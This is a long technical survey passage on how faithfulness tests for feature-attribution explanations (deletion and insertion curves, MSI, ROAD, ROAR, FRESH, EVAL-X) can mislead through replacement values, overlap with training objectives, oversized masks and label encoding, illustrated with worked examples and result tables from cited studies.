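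Trained explainers did badly in a recent comparison on time series. Abeywickrama, Eldele and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series*, tested TimeX and TimeX++, which train a network to mask the unimportant parts of a signal. They used both to explain their own classifier, ConceptTime, which cuts a signal into segments, matches each segment to a small vocabulary of recurring patterns, and classifies the sequence of matches. They deleted the highest-ranked segments first and recorded the classifier's accuracy.

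Abeywickrama and colleagues report that TimeX and TimeX++ did no better than random deletion on Epilepsy, which has 2,300 test recordings of brain activity, and HAR, which has 2,947 test recordings of activities such as walking and sitting. They attribute this to changing the input being an unreliable way to find reasons when a classifier already works through structured steps. This explanation seems incomplete, because GradientSHAP, which also explains the classifier from outside, beat random deletion on both datasets. The result is also weak evidence about how TimeX performs on ordinary classifiers, because it comes from a single unusual one.

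A method can evidently achieve a low deletion area without using information about how the classifier reached its answer. Abeywickrama and colleagues ranked segments by how closely each one matched its nearest pattern in the vocabulary. This ranking ignores which class the model predicted, and they say the classifier never receives these absolute distances. The ranking still had the best deletion area on Epilepsy (0.804) and nearly the best on HAR (0.418, against 0.411 for GradientSHAP). A close match probably tends to give the classifier a clearer signal, so the ranking isn't arbitrary.

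Scores on Epilepsy also span a narrow range. The dataset merges four of its five equally large classes into "no seizure", so a classifier that always answers "no seizure" is right about 80% of the time, which is close to the winning area of 0.804.

### Compared with masks optimised per image

Trędowicz and colleagues compared SEAMS, which optimises a new mask for every image, with nine other methods, none of them a trained explainer. Their results therefore don't show how much accuracy a trained explainer loses in exchange for speed. Their scores also can't be compared with those of LTX, because they tested only correctly classified images and filled removed areas with the average colour instead of black.

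Of the methods they did include, SEAMS scored highest on the least-relevant-first test for both transformers. On ViT-B/16 it scored 68.1, ahead of the runner-up, the gradient-based method DAVE, at 61.9. On DeiT-III-B/16 it scored 71.6, ahead of iGOS++, which also optimises a mask for each image, at 65.3. Optimising per image doesn't guarantee a good score, though, since Extremal Perturbations does it too and scored 55.7 on ViT-B/16, barely above integrated gradients at 54.0.

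The lead also depended on the data. On ImageNet with ViT-B/16, SEAMS had a 28-point lead over SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. On photographs of premature babies' retinas, with a different classifier, the lead was 3 points and not statistically significant.

When Trędowicz and colleagues removed the most relevant pixels first and filled the gaps with noisy estimates from neighbouring pixels, SEAMS came fourth on ViT-B/16. Lower is better in this test, and SEAMS had an area under the curve of 39.7, compared with 23.2 for LeGrad, a gradient method for transformers. SEAMS had beaten LeGrad by nearly 12 points when the least relevant pixels were removed first.

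This is probably due in large part to SEAMS training only for sufficiency. In photographs of several objects of the same class, such as a basket of strawberries, it often marks only one or a few. As with the two seals, the marked part is sufficient but not necessary, so deleting it changes the prediction less. SEAMS therefore scores as either the best of these methods or a mediocre one, depending on which end of the ranking the test starts from.

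### When the test repeats the training loss

Training often optimizes an explainer for what the deletion and insertion tests measure. The usual loss rewards a high f_c(z) and a small mask. If the mask is hard, z is the input that an insertion test reaches after restoring the features the mask keeps. Training therefore raises one point on the insertion curve, and the size penalty moves that point to the left. An inverted-mask term lowers the model's confidence after the highlighted features are removed, which lowers a point on the deletion curve.

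Grad-CAM and integrated gradients don't optimise either curve. When an explainer beats them, this shows that its training worked and carried over to new inputs. It is much weaker evidence that the explainer has found what the model uses, because the adversarial masks described earlier were also good at changing a model's confidence.

For LTX, Barkan and colleagues used POS or NEG itself to pick the best version of the explainer for each image. In one of their examples, the test had to black out 20% of the pixels to change the prediction before tuning, but only 10% after four tuning steps. They then reported POS and NEG scores for the selected masks, although the competing methods had no such selection.

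They didn't choose masks by their insertion or deletion scores, but reported both for the version with the best POS score. NEG and insertion both remove the least relevant pixels first, so one would expect LTX to have similar leads on the two. On ViT-B, it led by 10.2 points on NEG and 5.4 on insertion. On ResNet-101, it led by 5.4 points on NEG and trailed by 1.0 on insertion. The scores measure different things, so these gaps aren't strictly comparable, but weaker results on insertion are what one would expect if selection accounted for part of the NEG result.

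In Formby and colleagues' experiment, the tests fill the removed regions with the same kind of noise that the classifier was trained on. Their insertion curve levels off once about half the pixels are back, which matches the average mask weight. They take this as evidence that the masks are faithful, but the classifier could also do well at that point because the half-restored image resembles its training images. Occlusion benefits less from this resemblance because its rankings played no part in the training.

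A deletion test can also miss the same errors as the explainer's training if both use the same replacement value. The explainer for the café's profit dropped the temperature on cold days because replacing it with 0 left the prediction unchanged. A deletion test that also replaces it with 0 finds no change, so it scores the omission as correct.

Trędowicz and colleagues tried to separate the score from the optimisation by testing masks on a second network, using 100 images and keeping the top 10% of pixels. SEAMS masks optimised for the small transformer ViT-S/16 gave a class probability of 58.8% on that network and 53.6% on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network not used in the optimisation. Integrated gradients computed on ViT-S/16 gave only 28.1% on ConvNeXt-Tiny. The SEAMS scores evidently don't depend only on quirks of one network.

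However, good scores on a second network aren't quite evidence of faithfulness to the first. When Trędowicz and colleagues optimised masks for the two networks separately, the masks overlapped by only 0.13, where 1 means identical, while repeated runs on the same network overlapped by about 0.6. So each network had its own mask, yet masks made for either one also worked fairly well on the other. Many different small regions of a photograph seem to be enough for a classifier, so the fact that a mask preserves the prediction can't show which regions the classifier relied on. Even randomly scattered pixels preserved 43.9% of the probability on ConvNeXt-Tiny, partly because the test's filling method reconstructs an image well from evenly spread points.

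### Masks that keep too much

Singh and colleagues show another weakness of these tests with two masks for the same image of a handwritten digit on a noisy background. One mask covers the digit fairly closely, while the other also highlights large, unrelated areas. The focused mask scores 0.981 for insertion and the oversized one scores 0.986, and both score 0.118 for deletion.

Part of the reason is how these tests step through the mask. Ordinary tests add or remove a fixed share of the features at each step. Singh and colleagues also use a version that gradually lowers a threshold and restores or removes every pixel whose weight is above it, starting with those above 0.98, then those above 0.96. The sizes of the weights matter in this version, but large weights are always an advantage. In the three-feature example, the mask (0.9, 0.6, 0.3) gets 0.705 for insertion and 0.295 for deletion.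 The mask (0.99, 0.98, 0.97), which keeps almost everything, gets 0.938 and 0.062. It scores better on both tests because almost the whole input is restored or removed at the start.

Their own explainer, LAX, which learns masks for a frozen classifier, probably benefits from this. On photographs of birds, LAX scored 0.767 for insertion with thresholds, and Grad-CAM scored 0.665. When each step restored a fixed percentage of the pixels instead, LAX scored 0.772 and Grad-CAM scored 0.768.

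The fixed-percentage version has the opposite weakness because it ignores the mask's size completely. It can, however, give a low score to a mask that weights all pixels almost equally. When Formby and colleagues removed the term that limits mask size, their masks on the small images of CIFAR-100 became almost uniformly white, and the insertion score fell from 61.1 to 27.4. The score fell because the order of nearly equal weights is close to arbitrary. An almost uniform mask can still avoid a low score if it ranks the important pixels correctly and gives the irrelevant ones slightly lower weights.

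### A score that charges for size

Singh and colleagues propose a different score, Minimality-Sufficiency Integration (MSI). It divides the pixels at a threshold α, usually 0.5, and combines three quantities:

separation = accuracy with only the pixels above α − accuracy with only the other pixels

ranking = average accuracy while restoring the pixels above α − average accuracy while removing them

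MSI = ½ · (separation + ranking) − share of pixels at or above α

The removal part of the ranking term first takes out everything below α, so the background can't support the prediction. On the digit image, the focused mask covers 25% of the pixels and has an MSI score of 0.617, while the oversized mask covers 89% and scores −0.019, so the new score does distinguish the two.

MSI also penalises a mask less than a deletion test does when the input contains duplicate evidence. Suppose a photograph shows two seals, each filling 10% of it, and the classifier predicts "seal" whenever at least one is visible and never otherwise. A mask that gives one seal a weight of 1 and everything else 0 has a separation of 0, because the other seal is still visible in the rest of the picture. Its ranking term is 1, so its MSI is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. A mask that marks both seals gets 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Scoring the second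 mask higher seems sensible if the user wants to see all the evidence, but less so if one seal is enough.

The results on CIFAR-10 are harder to interpret. The table shows insertion and deletion results with weight thresholds. The last row is calculated from an assumed accuracy of 94% on complete images, which the published scores imply, and 10% on blank ones.

| Mask | Insertion | Deletion | Before size penalty | Size penalty | MSI |
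|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAX | 0.739 | 0.581 | 0.345 | 0.337 | 0.007 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.637 | 0.384 | 0.374 | 0.599 | −0.225 |
| Finer-CAM | 0.621 | 0.411 | 0.347 | 0.553 | −0.206 |
| Every pixel at weight 1 | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 1 | −0.16 |

LAX scores better than Grad-CAM on insertion but much worse on deletion. Singh and colleagues take this disagreement as a sign that the images contain several informative regions, which MSI captures better. But LAX's whole advantage on MSI comes from its smaller masks. Before the size penalty, LAX scores slightly below both Grad-CAM and its variant Finer-CAM.

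A mask that highlights the entire image would also beat Grad-CAM and Finer-CAM, even though the score is meant to discourage oversized masks. The penalty is one point for each percentage point of the image that the mask highlights, whatever the size of the object. Nothing in the method shows that this is the right weight, and halving it would put the full mask far ahead of LAX.

Researchers are also free to choose the threshold. Singh and colleagues recommend searching for the value that gives the highest MSI for a given model and dataset, and they use 0.4 on CIFAR-10. At that threshold, Grad-CAM's masks cover 60% of the image. Squaring Grad-CAM's weights would keep the pixels in the same order but shrink the mask, which would change its MSI. This puts a method that spreads its weights evenly at a disadvantage against one that learned to push them towards 0 and 1.

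MSI also measures accuracy against the correct labels, although Jacovi and Goldberg say that tests of faithfulness should not use human-provided labels. LAX is trained on the correct labels too, and on an objective that Singh and colleagues designed to approximate MSI. Its high MSI scores therefore have the same problem, that the training objective overlaps with the test.

The components of MSI may be more useful than the total. On CIFAR-10, LAX highlights about a third of the image, compared with 60% for Grad-CAM, but separates relevant from irrelevant pixels slightly less well. On the digit images, LAX scores much higher than Grad-CAM even before the size penalty (0.787 against 0.509), so its advantage there doesn't depend on how heavily the score penalizes mask size.

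## How the replacement for removed features changes the verdict

An image classifier that takes 50,176 pixels needs 50,176 numbers, so a tester can't remove a pixel without putting another value in its place. The classifier treats that value as part of the picture. Air looks black in an X-ray, so blacking out the heart produces a picture of a chest with a block of air where the heart should be. If the classifier's confidence drops, the cause may be that it was using the heart, or just that the chest is unlike any in its training data.

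Most masked inputs are out of distribution in this sense. The usual complaint is that nobody can tell whether a drop comes from missing information or from the unfamiliar input. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, reply that there is no ambiguity for a single trained model, because only the features changed. They object instead that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, but the model's output on unfamiliar inputs depends heavily on random initialization and incidental design choices.

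One example is a BERT model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To explain a prediction, a tester replaces the word with BERT's placeholder token. Every importance score then depends on the model's output for the placeholder, but the model learned nothing about the placeholder from the sentiment data. Two such models could make the same prediction for every word in the dictionary and still produce different importance scores for the same word.

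### One ranking, two verdicts

The classifier f(x) = σ(3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ − 3) and the input (1, 1, 1) show how much the replacement can matter. These are the areas from a deletion test, where lower is better:

| Order of removal | Replacement (0, 0, 0) | Replacement (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.373 | 0.803 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0.577 | 0.652 |
| Average of all six orders | 0.500 | 0.762 |

With zeros, the order 1, 2, 3 is the best of the six. With (1, 0, 0) it comes fourth and does worse than the average order, because x₁ already equals its replacement and removing it changes nothing. For any classifier of this form, with coefficients wⱼ, the best deletion order ranks the features by

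wⱼ (xⱼ − bⱼ)

where bⱼ is the replacement value. The three features get 3, 2 and 1 with the first replacement, and 0, 2 and 1 with the second.

A tester could reasonably use either replacement. If most inputs had the values (1, 0, 0), replacing each removed feature with its median would mean using those values. The test would then show what distinguishes this input from a typical one, rather than from a blank one as the test with zeros does. An explainer trained with one replacement learns which features matter relative to that replacement, so it can score poorly on a test that uses another, even if its training worked perfectly.

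Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, make a similar argument for linear models. They prove that when removed features are replaced with zero, methods that rank features by wⱼxⱼ, such as integrated gradients and occlusion, get the best deletion scores. They claim that if the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each removed feature, methods that rank by wⱼ alone, such as plain gradients, score best.

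The second proof seems to have the direction backwards. The noise raises each feature by ½ on average, so the model's output rises most when the feature with the largest coefficient is disturbed first, which counts against that order in a deletion test. In the example, the sum inside σ starts at 3. Disturbing the features in the order 1, 2, 3 raises it to 4.5, 5.5 and 6 on average, while the order 3, 2, 1 raises it to 3.5, 4.5 and 6. The conclusion still holds, because here the best order under zeros becomes the worst under noise.

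### What happens to rankings on real classifiers

Picard and colleagues also ran deletion tests on ResNet50, an image classifier, with more than 15 explanation methods and over 2,000 ImageNet images. They tried 11 replacements, including noise, constant values, local averages, shuffled pixels and images that kept only part of the original's frequencies. The ranking of the methods changed a lot with the replacement, on both ResNet50 and a vision transformer. The methods they analyse are gradient methods, such as SmoothGrad, and methods that perturb the input, such as RISE, which averages the results of many random masks, so none is a trained explainer.

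Insertion rankings were much steadier than deletion rankings on ResNet50, but Picard and colleagues favor deletion. An insertion test starts with an image made entirely of replacement values, and about 80% of the score came from steps where the image was still far from the training data, measured by the distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal features. In deletion tests, about 80% of the score came from steps where the image was still reasonably close to the training data. A steady insertion ranking may therefore mostly reflect which methods bring the image close to the training data fastest.

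None of the usual replacements both removed information well and kept the image familiar. Even an image made up entirely of replacement values often led the network to predict some class with confidence. The paper's remedy is to compute a "blank" image for each network by searching for one that brings the activations just before the final layer to zero while keeping the strength of each spatial frequency at the dataset average. This balanced the two goals better than the other replacements did, and it leaves the explained model unchanged. However, the paper doesn't show that using the blank image ranks explanations more correctly, which would require a model whose reasons were already known.

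The breast MRI study by Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compares fewer replacements but includes a random ranking. They tested seven methods on a transformer that sorts scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. All seven methods compute their maps from gradients or attention weights, so again none was a learned mask. Black and white replacements used intensities beyond anything in the test scans. Attention masking used no replacement value at all, but stopped the transformer from attending to the removed patches. They compared all four replacements only on the five methods whose maps are specific to one class. These are the deletion areas for four of the five and for a random ranking:

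| Ranking | Black | Image minimum | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout lead in every column, with gaps between them well inside the margins of error, and HiResCAM always comes last of the five. Poolpol and colleagues' conclusion that the ranking depends strongly on the replacement therefore seems too strong. The gap between the methods and a random ranking changes far more. The best method beats the random ranking by 0.009 with black patches and by 0.176 with attention masking. In a test with only black patches, HiResCAM would have appeared no better than chance.

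They chose attention masking for their remaining experiments because they consider it the most principled way to remove a patch. The choice is reasonable, though a wider spread between methods doesn't by itself prove that a test is more accurate. The classifier was right on only 57% of the test scans, so the results may not carry over to stronger models.

Trędowicz and colleagues provide some direct evidence about soft masks, although SEAMS optimises them one image at a time. They optimised the masks with partly blurred content in the removed area, then scored them with grey or blur there instead. Over ten images, the average probability of the class was 0.68 with grey and 0.93 with blur. The probability rose from 0.34 to 0.93 for a photograph of a spaniel but stayed at 0.97 for a carousel. They take the lower average with grey as a sign that the masks rely on the coarse shapes and colours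 that survive blurring. If so, what the spaniel mask kept was not sufficient on its own, and the blurred background supplied part of the evidence.

### Filling the gap with something plausible

If strange replacements confuse the model, an obvious fix is to make them less strange. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) fill each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, giving each of the four direct neighbours a weight of 1/6 and each of the four diagonal ones 1/12. Where neighbours are missing too, the method solves for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise. They call the resulting test ROAD, for "remove and debias".

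Their main aim was to hide the shape of the mask, which can give away the class much as an encoding explainer does. They split what a filled image x′ reveals about the class C into three parts, where M is the mask and I stands for mutual information:

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The first term on the right, which the test should measure, is what the image reveals to someone who already knows the mask. The second is what the shape of the mask reveals. The third is the part of the mask's information that can't be recovered from the filled image. With a fixed colour, anyone can read the mask off the image, so the third term is zero and the second counts in full. On CIFAR-10, a network that saw only the masks reached almost 80% accuracy, against 85% for a network that saw the full images.

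A frozen model hasn't learned to use mask shapes, so this leak mainly affects tests that retrain a network on the masked images. But the smoother filling also made tests of the original model more consistent. Rong and colleagues ranked eight gradient methods, none of them a learned mask, by removing either the most or the least relevant pixels first. Without retraining, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.01 with a fixed colour and 0.58 with their filling. The rankings with and without retraining also became similar, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders. Rong and colleagues therefore drop the retraining, which cuts the time to evaluate one method from about 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

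Agreement between two tests doesn't show that either is right, since both now use the same filling. ROAD also has a bias of its own, because neighbouring pixels can restore a scattered set of missing pixels much better than a large hole. Trędowicz and colleagues removed the least relevant pixels first, with both ROAD and the average colour. Higher is better:

| Method | ViT-B/16, average colour | ViT-B/16, ROAD | DeiT-III-B/16, average colour | DeiT-III-B/16, ROAD |
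|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 68.1 | 80.2 | 71.6 | 85.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 54.0 | 83.1 | 44.7 | 85.6 |
| Input times gradient | 41.7 | 79.6 | 28.3 | 81.6 |

When the replacement changed, SEAMS went from 14 points ahead of integrated gradients to 3 points behind on ViT-B/16. On DeiT-III-B/16, its lead over input times gradient shrank from 43 points to less than 4. Trędowicz and colleagues explain that most methods recover the original prediction once enough pixels are restored, which brings their scores closer together. They add that methods that assign negative scores to pixels gain from removing the evidence against the class first. The gradient methods may also benefit from their speckled maps, because scattered pixels provide more information for filling in the rest of the image.

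When the test removes the most relevant pixels first, the bias probably runs the other way, because a compact hole is hard to fill. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that blurring the maps, or spreading their local maxima, usually improved their ROAD scores. Neither operation uses information about the model, so neither can make a map more faithful in the sense of containing more information about the model. This bias matters for trained explainers because a roughness penalty also produces compact regions.

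A generative model can fill a gap far more realistically than an average of neighbours. The explained model again stays the same, but Picard and colleagues point out a serious flaw. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, and the explanation correctly ranks the snow first. When the test removes the snow, the generator fills the gap around the husky with snow again. The classifier's confidence hardly changes, so the correct explanation gets a bad score. If the test removes the dog instead, the generator may fill the space with more snow.

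The same thing can happen with tabular data. Suppose a credit model reads only July's bill, and June's bill is nearly always the same. A generator given June's bill will restore July's almost exactly, so deleting July's bill has almost no effect and the test suggests that the model doesn't use it. Filling in a removed feature from the remaining ones tests whether it held information that the others lacked, so the result depends on the data as well as the model.

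### Leaving the gap empty

Some models don't need a replacement value. A transformer can ignore a patch or a word, and a text classifier can process a sentence with some words cut out. Hase and colleagues compared five ways of handling removed words on BERT and RoBERTa, a related language model. For each one, they removed the same random 20%, 50% or 80% of the words and measured how far accuracy fell. Because the removed words were the same, they attribute any difference between the methods to how unfamiliar the resulting input was.

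Attention masking and the placeholder token did best. Cutting the words out was up to 4.7 points worse than attention masking for RoBERTa, and replacing their vectors with zeros was up to 10.5 points worse than the placeholder for BERT. Averaging over words guessed by a language model was often more than 10 points worse than the best option, even though it was the only method that produced ordinary text, possibly because a fluent guess can introduce evidence for another class. If so, the loss of accuracy isn't due only to the input being unfamiliar to the model.

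Removing an edge from a graph leaves no gap to fill, but the removal isn't neutral either. PGExplainer, a trained explainer for graph networks, weights each edge using a frozen network's internal vectors for the two nodes the edge joins. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds. A graph network computes each atom's vector from its neighbours, so an atom that has lost its bonds can get a vector unlike any from training. Removing half a ring may also leave a structure that no real molecule has.

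The usual fidelity scores for graphs, Fid+ and Fid−, are comprehensiveness and sufficiency for the set of highlighted edges. For a molecule with 30 bonds, of which the mask highlights six, Fid− gives the network a fragment with 24 bonds missing. Researchers have proposed sampled versions that stay closer to real graphs:

sampled Fid+ = f_c(G) − average of f_c(G with each highlighted edge deleted with probability p)

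sampled Fid− = f_c(G) − average of f_c(G with each other edge deleted with probability q)

Setting p and q to 1 gives the ordinary scores. With q = 0.1, a typical draw removes two or three of the 24 other bonds, so the network's input stays close to the original molecule. These scores are still computed on the original model, but they are a weaker test. If the mask has missed a bond whose removal would lower the output by 0.5, that bond is removed in only a tenth of the draws and adds about 0.05 to the average. A good sampled Fid− also can't show that the six highlighted bonds would be enough by themselves.

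### Training the model to expect gaps

Hase and colleagues propose changing the model instead of the replacement. For every training example, they add a copy that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words and has the same label, so the model learns what to predict from partial inputs. In the café example, a model trained this way probably wouldn't treat a missing temperature as 0°C. Removing the temperature on a cold day should then change its prediction, and a deletion test could detect the omission.

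The extra training lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points on average over six datasets. When random words were removed, the new models were up to 22.9 points more accurate than ordinary ones, and the choice of replacement hardly mattered. The same words were missing for both kinds of model, so the difference roughly shows how much of the ordinary models' error came from unfamiliar input rather than missing information.

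The explanations then scored worse, often by a wide margin. Hase and colleagues tried many random sets of words as explanations and kept the best. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the comprehensiveness of the best set fell from 55.8 to 31.6 points. They suggest that high scores are easy to get on an ordinary model because many unfamiliar inputs push its confidence close to 0 or 1. A high score on a model that has never seen masked inputs can therefore be due partly to how that model responds to unfamiliar inputs.

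This repair probably does the most to reduce the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but it explains a new model with different parameters, which may rely on different words than the original. That is fine if people then use the new model, as Hase and colleagues intend. But if a hospital wants to know why its existing classifier flagged an X-ray last week, this method would explain a different classifier. The new model is also trained only on inputs with randomly chosen gaps, so the regular patterns of a learned mask could still be unfamiliar. Hase and colleagues have no results on this, because they dropped a trained explainer after it did far worse than the other methods in early experiments.

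### A bad mask or a confused model

A mask can score poorly because it ranked the wrong features highly, or because the replacement disrupted the model so much that the ranking hardly mattered. Random masks of the same size can help show which happened. If they score about as badly as the mask under test, the score can't distinguish a faithful mask from an unfaithful one. This is roughly what happened in the MRI study, where black patches made confidence collapse whichever patches were removed first, so HiResCAM's failure to beat chance was no evidence against it. If random masks score clearly better, disruption that affects all masks equally can't explain the gap, and the mask under test is probably bad, at least for that replacement.

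A control mask of the same size as the mask under test can still be unfair if the replacement affects some shapes more than others. Trędowicz and colleagues kept 10% of the pixels in each of 100 images and filled in the rest with ROAD. Pixels scattered at random preserved 51.6% of the class probability on ViT-S/16, while a box in the centre of the image preserved only 13.5%. Neither choice used any information about the model. Integrated gradients scored 28.3%, which is worse than the scattered pixels but much better than the box. A fairer control would have the same shape as the mask under test, such as a mask from another image or the same mask moved to a random position.

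Beating a random mask is also an easy test for an explainer trained on the same kind of score. The random search by Hase and colleagues ran the model up to about 1,000 times per explanation and used no other information about how the model worked, yet it beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, by up to 21.5 points. A learned mask may outscore the average random mask in the same way, by finding inputs to which the model happens to respond well. Adversarial masks would pass this test easily, since they change the model's confidence far more than random masks of the same size do.

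## Evaluators trained separately: what they catch and miss

A tester can avoid giving the explained model unfamiliar, partial inputs by scoring explanations with a separate network, called the evaluator model. The evaluator learns to predict the label from partial inputs, so the inputs it scores resemble its training data. The result depends heavily on which partial inputs it learns from. If they come from the explainer's own masks, the evaluator can learn a code in which the explainer's choice of mask signals the label.

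### Retraining after removal

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", comes from *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). The tester ranks the features of every input in the dataset, removes the highest-ranked share, say 10%, and trains a new model on what is left, then repeats this with larger shares. If a new model is much less accurate than the original, the removed features held information that the rest of the input couldn't supply.

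Retraining helps separate lost information from unfamiliar inputs. In an experiment on artificial data, accuracy stayed level until removal reached the informative features, after 75% of all features were gone. But retraining takes a lot of computation. The paper runs each training configuration five times to even out chance differences, so comparing four explanation methods at five removal levels would take 100 runs.

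A retrained model can also switch to evidence that the original model ignored. The credit model reads only July's bill, but if that bill is removed, a retrained model learns to read June's. Its accuracy hardly changes, so the correct explanation gets a bad score. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* acknowledges that if several features are completely redundant, the score may not change until all of them are removed.

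High scores can also be misleading. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* reports that altering finished explanations without using the model often improved both ROAR and ROAD scores, and that blurrier masks tended to score better on all three image datasets.

The retrained model can also learn from the shape of the mask. If the tester removes the highlighted features, this usually counts against the explanation, because accuracy stays high when the position of the removed features reveals the class. The same leak produces an excellent score if the tester instead keeps only the highlighted features. Jethani and colleagues object to ROAR because retraining on the explainer's masks lets the new model learn whatever answer the masks encode.

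### Training only on the selected text

*Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) describes FRESH, a method for text that keeps the selected features and discards the rest. It has three parts. A language model processes the full text, and its attention weights or gradients are used to give every word an importance score. An extractor keeps the highest-scoring words, or the highest-scoring unbroken passage, up to a fixed length. A separate classifier receives only these extracts, both in training and when making predictions. The importance scores don't have to be faithful to the first model, because the separate classifier makes the final predictions.

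In the original FRESH paper, the classifier trains and predicts only on the text that the explanation selected. Puli and colleagues instead describe FRESH as predicting the label from the words that were not selected, as ROAR does, except that it deletes the selected words rather than masking them. Their proof that FRESH fails to detect encoding is therefore about a different procedure, although the original FRESH also fails on the same example.

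Classifiers that read only the extracts often do well. On film reviews, a classifier that read 30% of the text had an F1 score of 0.94, and one that read all of it had 0.95. On biomedical abstracts, the scores were 0.68 with 10% of the text and 0.73 with all of it. On single sentences, they were 0.81 with 20% of the text and 0.90 with all of it.

These results show that the extracts are enough for a new classifier to predict the label. But the choice of words can still carry information, because the first model read the whole text. For example, an extractor could keep "the" from every positive review and "a" from every negative one, and the classifier would learn the rule. Such a code is less likely here than under joint training, since the extractor follows fixed scores and gets no reward for helping the classifier. Prediction encoding can still occur without joint training, because the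 first model can infer the label from the full text before the extractor picks any words. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't readily explain why it selected a particular extract.

### Masks chosen by coin flips

Jethani and colleagues designed EVAL-X to give the evaluator practice with gaps without teaching it a code. The evaluator trains in the same way as REAL-X's predictor. With η for its parameters, training solves

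maximise over η: average of [ log q(y | x with features removed by coin flips) ]

The coin flips have nothing to do with the input, so the pattern of gaps is no guide to the label. With enough data and a flexible enough network, it learns the true probability of the label for every subset of features. The tester then gives it the features that an explainer selected:

EVAL-X score = average of log q(y | values of the selected features)

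The evaluator needs to be trained only once to compare any number of explanation methods. Jethani and colleagues checked it against separate models, each trained on one subset of the input features, and found similar scores.

The evaluator is designed for hard masks, so the tester should convert a soft mask into a hard one first. This also destroys any message hidden in the fractional weights.

### Digits and chest X-rays

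Jethani and colleagues measured the accuracy of each explainer's own predictor and then gave the same selections to EVAL-X. An ordinary model given every feature was right on 97.8% of the handwritten digits and 78.0% of the chest X-rays. The X-ray test used 300 images, about half of which should show an enlarged heart.

| Method | Digits, own predictor | Digits, EVAL-X | X-rays, own predictor | X-rays, EVAL-X |
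|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% | 75.0% | 70.3% |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% | 74.3% | 52.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% | 74.3% | 51.7% |

L2X kept a single pixel of each digit. Its predictor was the most accurate of the four, but EVAL-X did little better with that pixel than the 10% expected from guessing. This is very clear evidence of encoding, since nobody could read a digit from one pixel. BASE-X identified some 1s and 7s by selecting a few pixels or none at all.

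On the X-rays, the three jointly trained methods fell nearly to the 50% expected from guessing. With 300 images, chance can move a score by about six percentage points in either direction, so it could explain the differences among those three. REAL-X's lead of at least 16 points is much too large to be due to chance.

REAL-X has an advantage in this comparison because it trains its explainer against the same kind of network that does the scoring. Its predictor and the evaluator share a training objective, so they would agree if both were perfect. Yet REAL-X's score drops from its predictor to the evaluator by 7.1 points on the digits and 4.7 on the X-rays, perhaps because it picked features that suited its predictor's mistakes. A drop of that size therefore doesn't prove encoding, but L2X's drop of 84.6 points is far larger.

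INVASE's result on the digits is harder to interpret. Jethani and colleagues noticed that it selected much the same pixels whatever the digit was. If the selection had never varied, it couldn't have encoded anything. Its predictor's 93.1% would then have reflected only what those pixels contain, and the drop to 50.3% would have been the evaluator's error. But small variations in the selection could have encoded information, so the drop may well come from both encoding and evaluator error.

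Omitting the switch feature changes scores under EVAL-X much less than encoding the prediction in the selected pixels does. On Syn6, INVASE usually dropped the switch and REAL-X never did, but their AUROCs under EVAL-X were 0.868 for INVASE and 0.873 for REAL-X. On Syn4, L2X also usually dropped the switch, but its accuracy rose from 67.1% to 68.4% when EVAL-X replaced its own predictor. A reader looking only for a large drop would have missed the omitted switch in both cases.

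### Weak and strong detection

Puli and colleagues define two standards for a test of explanations. A test is a weak detector if no explanation that encodes can get the best possible score. It is a strong detector if every explanation that doesn't encode scores higher than every explanation that does. Weak detection protects only people who find a best-scoring explanation, while strong detection would also protect someone choosing between two mediocre ones.

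The three-bit example shows how the tests differ. Its label matches the relevant bit (a or b, depending on c) 90% of the time, and the encoding explanation shows that bit but hides c. Scores are in nats (natural-log units). An evaluator scores 0 if it is certain and right, and ln 0.5 = −0.69 if it treats both labels as equally likely.

With full information, the evaluator gives the more likely label a probability of 0.9:

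0.9 · ln 0.9 + 0.1 · ln 0.1 = −0.33

If it sees only the relevant bit, EVAL-X has no idea why the explainer chose that bit, so its probability is 0.7. The label still matches the bit 90% of the time:

0.9 · ln 0.7 + 0.1 · ln 0.3 = −0.44

If the explanation always shows a, the probability is again 0.7, but now the label matches a only 70% of the time:

0.7 · ln 0.7 + 0.3 · ln 0.3 = −0.61

Puli and colleagues report the −0.44 and −0.69 for always showing c, and the other numbers in the table follow from the same probabilities. The ROAR score is the remaining uncertainty about the label after the selected bits are removed, so higher is better in every column.

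| Explanation | Encodes? | ROAR | Retrained on the selection, as in FRESH | EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The relevant bit and c | No | 0.69 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| The relevant bit only | Yes | 0.69 | −0.33 | −0.44 |
| Always a | No | 0.51 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
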